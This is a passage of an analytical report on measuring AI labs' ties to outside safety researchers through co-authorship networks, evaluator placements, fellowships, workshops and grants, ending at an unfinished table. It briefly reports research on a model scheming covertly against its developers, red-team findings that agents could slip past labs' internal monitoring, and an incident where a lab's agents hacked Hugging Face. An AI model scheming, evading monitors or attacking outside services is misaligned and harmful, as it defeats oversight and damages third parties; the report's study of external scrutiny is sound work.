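If the fellow counts as an outsider, three of the four papers have an outside author, so the external share is 75%. The E-I index is (38 − 62)/100, or −0.24. Assortativity also includes the ten links among the university authors on paper 3, which bring the total to 110. Of these, 72 (65.5%) join two people of the same type. Lab staff hold 73.6% of the link ends, so the same-type share expected by chance is 0.736² + 0.264², or 61.2%. The assortativity coefficient is (0.655 − 0.612)/(1 − 0.612), or 0.11.

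| Measure | Fellow counts as an outsider | Fellow counts as lab staff |
|---|---|---|
| External share | 75% | 50% |
| E-I index, unweighted | −0.24 | −0.42 |
| E-I index, Newman's weights | −0.31 | −0.46 |
| E-I index, square-root weights | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| Assortativity | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Sum of institution links | 7.17 | 4.87 |

This lab looks open by external share, somewhat closed by the E-I index and close to random by assortativity. Whether one fellow counts as an insider or an outsider affects these results more than the choice of weights does. Paper 3 has an even larger effect, because it provides 25 of the 38 external links. Without that paper, and with the fellow counted as an outsider, the E-I index falls to −0.60, while the external share only drops to 67%.

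Betweenness and eigenvector centrality make little sense here. The lab is linked to three institutions that have no links to each other, so every path between them runs through the lab, and it gets the highest possible betweenness. If all links count equally, the lab also has the highest eigenvector score, at 1 against 0.58 for each of the others. But it ranks highest on both measures only because the analyst collected just the lab's own papers. Both measures require a sample of the whole field, including papers the lab had no part in.

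### Comparing with chance

Whether an external share of 75% is high depends on team size, since a longer author list is more likely to include an outsider by chance. Maganur and Kejriwal account for this by calculating how many papers would mix academic and industry authors if authors came together at random. If a share *p* of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry, a paper with *k* authors is mixed with probability 1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When 80% of authors are academics, that is 32% for two authors, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Maganur and Kejriwal's Normalized Collaboration Index is the observed share of mixed papers divided by the average of this probability over the real team sizes.

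The index was typically between 0.23 and 0.37 from 2021 to 2025, or between 0.33 and 0.47 with the unknown papers reassigned, and never came near 1, the value for random mixing. Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that something suppresses collaboration between academia and industry, and suspect the cost of computing power. But random mixing is an unrealistic standard because people mostly write with colleagues they see every day. Two university departments in the same city would probably also score well below 1. The trend is more informative. Average teams grew from 4.4 to 5.5 authors, which should have produced more mixed papers by chance alone, yet the index did not rise. A lab, too, is best compared with other labs or with itself a few years earlier.

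### Labs in the 200-paper network

*What holds AI safety together?* applies most of these methods to AI safety. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The researchers chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field see as the canon. They started with landmark papers, then followed X, the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and the Google Scholar pages of prominent researchers. They checked the result against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook's references.

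More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers of any institution, but elite universities rank highest by eigenvector centrality and the labs rank much lower. The students therefore call the labs "surprisingly insular". Assortativity is 0.087, close to zero, which they think supports their view that work across institutions holds the field together.

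Low eigenvector centrality is weaker evidence about a lab than it seems. The lab may write few papers with outsiders, or it may write many with small nonprofits that have few other partners. In the second case, the lab would be open and might be giving more help to people who need it. External share or the E-I index would distinguish the two cases.

Fewer than 10% of the authors have different affiliations on different papers, but they make up more than 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how often an author links others in the network. Most of them are people who changed sector in mid-career, such as professors who joined a lab, rather than students who took a first job there. When a professor moves to a lab, she connects her old co-authors to her new ones. Her hiring therefore creates a bridge in the network between the university and the lab, even if no lab employee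 has ever written with an outsider. To measure how willing the lab is to work with outsiders, an analyst should count only papers that its employees wrote with independent researchers, using everyone's affiliation at the time of the work.

Readers of the study mostly objected to the choice of papers. One thought 200 was small, given that MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and listed several other programmes with their own collections. Another noted that just one paper in the set, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is cited by around 5,000 others, and that drawing a canon from a few reading lists shapes the conclusions. The students agreed that they should test a larger set. They had avoided keyword searches because people in the field use such different vocabularies that the results might be distorted, and they replied that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picks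 it. That is true, but a canon is a particularly risky sample for judging labs. The 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, an average of at least nine per paper, so the set leans towards the big-team papers for which labs are known.

### How the same lab can look closed or open

The 2026 conference count gives a different impression of the labs. Its compilers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. That share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The compilers then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations and funders, and picked the organisation that appeared to have led each paper.

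Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. But under lead attribution, which credits each paper to only one organisation, Google DeepMind has 42, behind MATS with 48 and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46.

Others therefore led 65 of Google DeepMind's 107 papers, or 61%, and these papers almost certainly had at least one author from outside the company. Some of those authors may work for other labs or depend on Google's money, so 61% is not an external share. Even so, the lab doesn't look especially insular. An analyst who used lead attribution to decide which papers belong to Google DeepMind would exclude these 65. If 12 of the 42 papers it led had an independent co-author, and all of the other 65 did too, the external share would be 29% among the papers it led and 72% among all its papers. Lead attribution is reasonable for asking who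 produces safety research, but a measure of ties should include every paper with a lab author.

Counting only conference papers also misses much of what labs write. The count's compilers acknowledge that much safety work appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts. Some topics hardly appear, such as AI control (preventing harm from a model that nobody trusts), which accounts for 9 of the 2,328 papers. University researchers need conference papers for their careers, so joint work is probably more likely than in-house work to appear at a conference. If a lab has 60 conference papers, 36 of them with independent co-authors, and puts another 40 in-house reports on its website, its external share is 60% at conferences but 36% overall. Analysts should therefore publish results for at least two sets of papers, one from conferences and one that includes the labs' own websites.

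Fellowship programmes can make papers hard to attribute in both datasets. The conference count treats a programme as the host organisation even if only the acknowledgements mention it, so it may credit MATS with a paper by a MATS fellow whose mentor is at Google DeepMind. The 200-paper study relies on affiliations, and a fellow may list the university where she is doing her doctorate. One reader suggested that this could explain why universities look so central, and the students accepted that the result might be an artefact. The conference count's compilers also admit a bias. They were lenient in naming non-corporate organisations as leaders, so they credited Mila with some papers that its members had only mentored or co-written, but did not credit Anthropic or Google DeepMind for the same kind of contribution.

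### Lab size

Researchers at a large lab have more colleagues to write with, which tends to lower the lab's E-I index. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers in the world, with 200 at one lab and 20 at another. If everyone chose co-authors at random, about 80% of the large lab's co-author links would lead outside the lab, compared with 98% of the small lab's. Their E-I indices would be 0.60 and 0.96, even though researchers at both labs chose co-authors in the same way. If half of each lab's links actually lead outside, both labs have an index of 0. But dividing that 50% by the share expected from chance gives 0.62 for the large lab and 0.51 for the small one, so the large lab is more open for its size.

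External share has the opposite bias, because large labs also tend to have large teams. If each co-author of a lab employee has a 10% chance of being an outsider, a paper with four co-authors has a 34% chance of including an outsider, and a paper with 19 has an 86% chance. Grouping papers by number of authors and comparing labs within each group removes most of this effect. When external share and the E-I index move in different directions, team size is the first explanation to check.

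### Papers that labs hold back

Measures of co-authorship can only count what labs allow people to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (cited in The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Researchers said the company held back work in which Google's own models did worse, as well as work that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Staff in London have since objected to legally binding limits on what they may say in public (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're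 Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

The reported dispute at OpenAI was about economics. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left over this, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between real research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He now works at METR. If he wrote a paper with his former colleagues soon after the move, a careless coder would record a new external tie for OpenAI. To prevent this, coders check each author's affiliations over the previous two years.

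None of this reporting shows how many safety papers the companies held back, and holding papers back could raise or lower the measures. Suppose a lab runs 100 safety projects, 40 of them with independent researchers. If it suppresses half of the in-house papers and publishes all the joint ones, perhaps because its partners insist on publishing, its external share rises from 40% to 57%. If it instead suppresses half of the joint papers, perhaps because outsiders are more likely to look for faults, the share falls to 25%. In both cases the number of published papers falls, so an analyst should always report the count next to the share. An embargo is easier to handle, because if the period under study ends at least six months before the analyst collects the papers, most of those delayed by a six-month embargo will have appeared.

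Publication rules can also affect outsiders who write without lab co-authors. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Both had just publicly endorsed editorial independence. Stan (2026) gives the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports but usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

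A count of joint papers can miss a lab's ties to the evaluators who scrutinize it most independently, because an evaluator with full editorial control may well publish alone. Yet a paper that lab staff helped to write, and could tone down, raises the lab's score.

### Which outsiders a lab reaches

A lab could write every paper with outsiders and still hear only from people who share its assumptions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the divide between AI safety researchers, who worry about deceptive models and loss of control, and AI ethics researchers, who study bias, accountability and present harms. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. For the co-authorship network, they kept the 4,564 authors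 with at least two papers and labelled each by the keywords in their work.

They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same field. If *h* is that share, the E-I index is 1 − 2*h*, or −0.66 here. The divide may be less sharp than this suggests, because 51% of the authors matched keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with two randomized versions. One kept the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors. The other kept each author's number of links but randomized whom they linked to. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% in the version with shuffled labels, which is good evidence of a real gap between the two groups.

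Their claim that the two fields depend on a few brokers has weaker support. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, but they lay on 52.9% even when the field labels were shuffled. Most of this concentration would therefore exist between any two groups in the network, much like the concentration Newman found in physics.

The study does not treat labs separately, so it can't show whether they are more cut off from ethics researchers than universities are. An analyst could find out by recording the field of each outside co-author. If, for example, 4% of a lab's outside co-authors work on ethics, compared with 15% for university safety groups, the lab draws on a narrower range of researchers. The lab's choice of topics might still explain the difference, since someone who studies hiring bias has little reason to join a paper on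 containing rogue models. A fairer test would compare papers on a subject that both fields study. Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety research on interpretability overlaps with ethics research on transparency, since both try to make opaque models understandable.

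## Measuring exchanges of people, access and shared workshops

A joint paper shows that lab staff worked with an outsider, but not what the lab let her see or whether it stopped her from publishing anything. Records of how people spend their time can show both. These records cover at least six kinds of exchange, and each could reveal something different about a lab.

| Exchange | What it could reveal | What else could explain it |
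|---|---|---|
| Lab employee seconded to an outside organisation | The lab will give up scarce staff time for work it doesn't direct | Influence over the host, or keeping an employee who wants a change |
| Outsider embedded in a lab | The lab will let someone look for its faults | A public pledge, pressure after an accident, free expert labour |
| Fellowship | The lab will pay to train people in safety research | Recruitment |
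| Mentoring | The lab lets its staff spend time on outsiders' projects | Recruitment, or the mentor's own enthusiasm |
| Permanent move | People who care about safety want to join the lab, or to leave it | Pay, location, the ordinary job market |
| Workshop | The lab will discuss unfinished work with critics | Publicity, recruitment, the lab's size |

A coder should record the staff a lab lends separately from the outsiders it hosts. When a lab lends an engineer to a nonprofit, it loses her work for months, and somebody else decides what she does. Hosting an outsider takes little staff time, but the outsider may find something embarrassing. METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, sent people into labs in 2026 or agreed to do so. Those placements are evidence of how much scrutiny a lab will accept, but not of whether it would lend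 its own staff.

Permanent moves are the hardest to interpret. Tom Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR would raise the count of people connecting the two, even though it followed a dispute. It is better to record moves under past and future employment, as with the former lab staff in government institutes, and leave them out of any total.

### What to record

A coder can fill in one sheet per placement, with seven basic fields: direction, person-weeks (the number of people multiplied by the weeks each one worked), who pays, access level, right to publish, redaction and later employment. The sheet should also record scope, because otherwise a lab could get full credit for letting someone examine one harmless system. The lab's response should be recorded as well, since it is needed to tell whether the lab wanted the findings or only wanted to host a visit.

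A list records access better than a grade does, because labs and evaluators use words like "deep", "substantial" and "employee-like" without agreed meanings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The coder can mark whether evaluators have access ("yes", "no" or "with approval") to each of six things: unreleased models, source code, internal documents, training records, conversations with staff and internal messages.

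Coders should record the right to publish and redaction in separate fields, because an evaluator can control every word of a report and still have to leave out the evidence behind it. They should also note under redaction whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. Readers who aren't told about a gap will take the report as complete and won't know to discount its conclusions.

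### Ryan Greenblatt at Anthropic

Greenblatt's access at Anthropic is an early case. The Future of Life Institute sheet dates its source to 2023, but Greenblatt was studying Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. A coder who copied the date would put the tie in the wrong year.

Greenblatt wanted to show that a model could start scheming, that is, working covertly against its developers' aims, without researchers forcing it to. He had done almost all of the project at Redwood, and access to Anthropic's models let him redo some experiments more simply and add new ones. He became a contractor because that was the most convenient arrangement. He asked for as little pay as possible, received less than he otherwise would have, and got no equity. The sheet therefore lists Anthropic as a payer, and he has a financial tie to the company even though he kept his job at Redwood.

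His contract required written permission each time he disclosed confidential information, which included information he created himself during the work. He described this as a standard agreement. He had no non-disparagement obligation, so he could criticise Anthropic in general terms, but he might have needed its permission to publish the evidence.

Greenblatt argued that such arrangements reduce conflicts of interest, because the researcher gets access to a lab's models without becoming its employee. A critic replied that most of the conflict remains, since anyone who hopes for another contract or future access has a reason to hold back criticism. Greenblatt accepted this for research that depends on access, but thought that having no equity and no permanent job still made a substantial difference. An analyst could get some evidence of how much conflict remains by comparing what formerly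 embedded researchers publish about their host with what they publish about other labs, though researchers friendly to a lab are also more likely to be embedded there.

The case is fairly good evidence about the safety culture of the people involved. Anthropic gave access for a project meant to show its own model behaving badly, which a company interested only in its reputation might have refused. But Greenblatt dealt mainly with the Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for such problems, and the rest of the company may have had little to do with the project.

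### METR and Redwood inside two labs

David Rein of METR carried out the three-week exercise at Anthropic in early 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the one at OpenAI, which he carried out with Adam Kaufman of Redwood from 21 July to 11 August. Both exercises revealed gaps in how the labs monitored their agents.

| Field | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
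|---|---|---|
| Direction | Into the lab | Into the lab |
| Person-weeks | 3 | 6 |
| Scope | Part of the internal monitoring and security systems | The monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July |
| Who pays | METR employed Rein; payment by Anthropic unknown | OpenAI reports no financial ties to METR; Redwood unknown |
| Access | Relevant internal systems and information; staff answered questions | Code, documents and monitor settings; about a dozen staff interviews |
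| Right to publish | Short post in March, fuller findings in May | Brief, high-level account, agreed in advance |
| Redaction | Some METR staff saw a redacted internal report | OpenAI could redact at its sole discretion |
| Lab's response | METR confirms some fixes | OpenAI reports fixes; METR has not evaluated them |
| Later employment | Rein still at METR in October 2026 | Too early to record |

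At Anthropic, Rein wrote a 26-page report for the company. METR adds that the gaps did not severely undermine the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers several companies and contains the fuller findings, says the idea came from a member of Anthropic's staff. This is a little more informative than an invitation from the communications department would have been, since it suggests that an employee wanted an outsider to look and that managers allowed it. The companies had no right to approve the publication of the *Frontier Risk Report*.

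OpenAI controlled the conditions of the visit more tightly. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two researchers were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. These rules are compatible with a good safety culture, because they protect models and code from theft. The publication terms are more of a problem. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that the full report ran to 61 pages and that the leaders of METR and Redwood received a redacted 38-page version. The public got a small subset. Unlike in some other engagements, METR had no independent right to describe what OpenAI had removed, although it endorses every finding that it did publish.

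The exercise still brought OpenAI bad publicity, which it could have avoided by never inviting the researchers. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reported the gaps on the day METR published. OpenAI says it has fixed everything that affected its production safeguards. METR itself reported that some fixes had been made at Anthropic, one of them within a day. The evidence describes more repairs at OpenAI than at Anthropic, but it rests on OpenAI's word, whereas part of the evidence about Anthropic comes from METR. A coder should therefore enter "claimed" for OpenAI and "partly confirmed" for Anthropic. A follow-up visit could settle the matter, and OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to another assessment of the monitoring.

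METR and Redwood also worked at OpenAI under different terms that summer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, by then a METR contractor, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. But they state in the report that, apart from the exceptions noted there, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The October account gives no such assurance, so each placement needs its own sheet, even when the same nonprofits and lab are involved.

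In one respect, the spring and summer exercises are better evidence of culture than later ones. METR notes that the Hugging Face incident became public, by coincidence, on the first day of the monitoring exercise. OpenAI had therefore agreed to host the researchers before it came under public pressure, although it may already have known about the incident, which had begun in June.

### Promises of employee-like access

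By September 2026 the labs had more reasons to host outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September in response to Anthropic. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent evaluators or auditors. After such pledges, even a lab that cares little about safety has to host somebody, so a placement alone is weaker evidence of safety culture than it was in March, and the terms of the placement matter more.

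Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late because some of the worst risks arise while a lab uses the model internally, long before release. It also argues that many risks depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as able to talk directly to employees and follow decisions as managers make them, so they could also answer some of the questions that nuclear inspectors ask on site.

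In October Anthropic began giving such access to a six-person METR team, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators, including holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is nevertheless paying another of its evaluators, Accenture, though it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture may be large enough to pass Anthropic's test, but it should still be recorded as a "yes" under funding.

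OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company, on 16 November. Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that the programme does not meet Altman's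 commitment. Both judgements seem right, and a coder can record the access itself without choosing between them.

A simple count of restrictions would make Apollo's terms with OpenAI look worse than they are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits on their work. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

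The rules on conversations are more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers ignored her warnings about a model, and no document confirmed it, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal but not what she said. Staff accounts of their managers are some of the most direct evidence of safety culture, and these terms make them the hardest evidence to publish.

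Transluce's six weeks were due to begin in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and desk space. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This power is reasonable given the lab's trade secrets, though a lab could also use it to favour friendly researchers. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and will be able to read that model's raw reasoning. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Even if the public report contains no serious findings, there could therefore be serious problems in the internal-only models, which are the main concern in Apollo's argument.

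Transluce will use its right to publish which extra access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how that affected its conclusions. Other evaluators could usefully seek the same right. A list of refusals is very good data for a coder because it shows what access a lab won't give, while most announcements describe only what a lab agreed to.

Goodfire's placement looks different from the other three. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the placement resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be very useful, but a coder should not treat a supplier that OpenAI considered buying as equivalent to a nonprofit that publishes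 its own verdict.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These protocols are relevant to the last field of the sheet because an evaluator who expects a job offer from the host has a reason to soften criticism. The coder should check where each embedded researcher works one and two years after the placement ends, to match the two-year window used for past employment.

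### Comparing time across labs

Person-weeks make it possible to add up placements of different lengths, but the totals change quickly. By the end of August 2026, METR and Redwood had spent 3 person-weeks at Anthropic and 6 at OpenAI on the monitoring exercise. They had also spent at most 3.6 person-weeks at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, if all three people were there on all six days and a week has five working days. With that upper estimate, OpenAI's total was about three times Anthropic's.

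If the six METR employees who joined Anthropic in October worked there full time, they had added about 44 person-weeks by 5 December, which would put Anthropic far ahead. Apollo's four-month placement at OpenAI would add roughly 100 person-weeks by the time it ends. Until Apollo or OpenAI documents work already done, the placement belongs in a separate column for announced ties.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
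|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, to end of August 2026 | 3 | 6–9.6 |
| METR, 15 October to 5 December, if full time | 44 | |
| Apollo, announced | | About 100 |

Ranking the two labs in August would have given the opposite result from ranking them in December, and neither ranking would be much evidence of a difference in culture. It is probably better to report whether a lab has hosted anyone under terms that let bad news become public, and to use person-weeks only to separate a serious effort from a token one. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly, and three weeks in one year falls well short of that standard.

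Labs can also be compared by counting publications. From October 2025 to early November 2026, METR's dated list of updates has seven entries on tests or reviews of Anthropic's models, systems or reports, and three on OpenAI's. The difference is mostly due to reviews of Anthropic's written risk reports, which are valuable but don't require anyone to move into an office. The list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so a coder has to search both parties' sites instead of relying on one index.

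Scorecards have the same problem with dates. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the July 2026 edition of its index on 3 June, after METR's visit to Anthropic and before either visit to OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI led the category on risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with outside testers. The indicators for external testing and for supporting external research are in different categories, and an embedded assessment could earn credit under both. An analyst who combines the two indicators should check that one visit doesn't count twice.

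Much outside testing takes place without anyone moving into a lab, and the recording sheet can cover it with small changes. The coder enters days of access before release instead of person-weeks and notes whether the tester had a version without safety filters. If the lab has the final say over what the system card (the document it publishes about a new model) includes about the test, and the tester publishes nothing separately, the coder should treat the result as the lab's own statement.

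The Future of Life Institute's survey had six questions about outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. Taking part is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond already loses some credit. Access and publication rights for the four companies that didn't respond should be recorded as "unknown" unless other documents provide the answer.

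### Fellowships and mentoring

Fellowships put many more junior people in contact with labs. On the recording sheet, Anthropic's fellows look quite different from METR's staff because nobody expects the fellows to evaluate the lab that hosts them. A large fellowship programme shows that a lab will spend money on training safety researchers, but it provides little evidence of how the lab reacts to criticism.

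The share of fellows whom the host later hires would help test the recruitment explanation, but coders need to be careful with fellows they can't trace. Suppose a lab has had 40 fellows, of whom it hired 16, 14 went elsewhere, and 10 left no public record. The share hired is between 40% and 65%. Dropping the 10 untraced people gives 53%, which is probably too high, because a lab's new employees tend to appear on its papers and web pages, while people who leave the field often leave no public record.

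Even an exact hiring share wouldn't show that the lab ran the programme to recruit, since it would want to hire some of these people anyway. Comparing the fellows with applicants who only just missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's effect on hiring. If the lab later hired 40% of the fellows and 15% of those applicants, the programme may account for up to 25 percentage points of the fellows' hiring rate. The coder should also record which team each person joined. Hiring sixteen fellows as safety researchers would give the same share as hiring sixteen as product engineers, but would suggest a different reason for running the programme.

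Mentoring requires less of a lab and is harder to observe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheet lists "a high number" of mentors at MATS for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one for OpenAI. "A high number" can't be compared with an exact count, so a coder should count each lab's mentors on the list for one cohort and divide by the number of safety researchers at that lab. For example, ten mentors from a lab with 200 safety researchers would be 5%, while four from a lab with 20 would be 20%.

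Mentoring takes little time. A mentor who gives two hours a week for twelve weeks spends 24 hours, or 0.6 of a forty-hour week, so ten mentors spend 6 person-weeks. METR and Redwood spent the same amount of time on OpenAI's monitoring system. But a mentor can work without showing anyone how the lab operates, so person-weeks should never be added across different kinds of exchange.

It also matters whether researchers mentor during work hours or in their own time. A lab that counts mentoring as part of the job gives up a little staff time, whereas mentoring in the evenings shows that the researchers care about training newcomers, but not whether their managers do. A coder can find out by asking a few mentors, and should enter "unknown" until then.

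### Workshops

A lab can take part in a workshop by helping to organise it, funding it, speaking at it or attending it. Each of these needs a separate count, as does any joint work that follows.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers (of 6) | 0 | 1 |
| Sponsorship | $25,000 | None |
| Speakers (of 12) | 3 | 1 |
| Attendees (of 150) | 30 | 4 |
| New joint projects within 18 months | 0 | 2 |

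Lab A looks much more involved when measured by attendance, but Lab B does when measured by what came of the event. Attendance is the least informative measure for either lab, because a lab with an office nearby can send thirty people for almost nothing, a large lab has more people to send, and a recruiter counts as much as a researcher. Attendance lists are also often private, and registration lists include people who never came.

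Organising takes more effort and gives a lab some influence over the programme. An organiser from a lab might invite its critics or leave them out, so the coder should look at who spoke as well as who organised. Sponsorship is a money tie and belongs with the lab's other payments, where $25,000 is small. A talk is better evidence if the speaker presented unpublished results or a failure and then took questions, and worse if she described work already on the lab's website.

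New joint work is the most useful workshop outcome to count, but it needs a strict definition. The coder can count a paper, dataset or funded project only if it involves a lab employee and an independent researcher who had not worked together before. One of them should also confirm that the workshop played a part, because people in a small field meet in many places. Otherwise, the coder could credit the workshop with a project the partners had already planned.

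The numbers will usually be too small for fine comparisons. If the other 116 people at the workshop were all independent researchers, Lab B's four attendees could have formed 464 new pairs with them, and two of those pairs started projects. If one project also started among 464 similar pairs who were not both at the event, the workshop might account for one of Lab B's two projects or for neither, since a difference between one and two could easily be chance. An analyst would have to combine many workshops over several years to learn much about a single lab.

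## Measuring money from labs to outside researchers

Labs announce far larger sums for outside safety research than the $25,000 workshop sponsorship in the last example, but an announced sum is a poor measure of what a lab gives. The lab may pay it over several years, other donors may supply part of it, and some of it may be free use of the lab's models rather than cash.

### From announcement to payment to paper

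OpenAI's 2023 grant programme is a good one to trace because the nonprofit that controls OpenAI files public tax returns. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million that December, "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former head of Google, for research on aligning AI systems smarter than people. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half for a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

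OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 Superalignment research grants to 12 universities and institutes and one nonprofit, EleutherAI. The grants total $4,927,000, about half of the announced amount. The largest were $950,000 each, to Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, so those two payments may be fellowships that OpenAI paid through the students' universities.

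The other $5.07 million could have gone out in later years, or the company or Schmidt could have paid it directly. OpenAI may also never have awarded some of it. The return does rule out large payments from the nonprofit to individuals or to recipients abroad, since the nonprofit reported no more than $5,000 for any of those categories. OpenAI signed the return in November 2025, almost two years after the announcement, so an analyst who wants confirmed payments has to accept old data.

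The grant figure in a nonprofit's tax return also leaves out what its affiliated company gives directly. The *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists $2.64 million in grants from OpenAI's nonprofit, but it also reports that OpenAI as a whole gave over $15 million in grants and API credits (prepaid use of its models through a programming interface). The difference of more than $12 million has no breakdown, and much of it may have been unrelated to safety.

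Papers are the last stage, and they give yet another total. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) thanks OpenAI for API credits, without giving an amount, and also thanks Flemish, European and American public funders. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) thanks Meta for travel grants, logistical help and the workshop where the work began, and states that Meta had no editorial input. A coder can record a tie to a lab from either paper but can't determine its dollar value.

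Many papers may not mention lab funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) found more than 1,000 people on Meta's own list of those it had funded or given fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. These counts don't give a rate of nondisclosure, because one person may write five papers with a grant and another none. The paper also found authors who disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests, which suggests that many researchers don't regard such money as a conflict. Sometimes nondisclosure is the funder's choice, as with OpenAI's initially undisclosed funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

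A funding announcement shows what a lab was willing to promise, the payment shows what it paid, and a paper's acknowledgements show which work the money supported. A dataset should record these in separate columns and never add figures from different columns together.

### Kinds of money

| Kind | What to record | Why to keep it separate |
|---|---|---|
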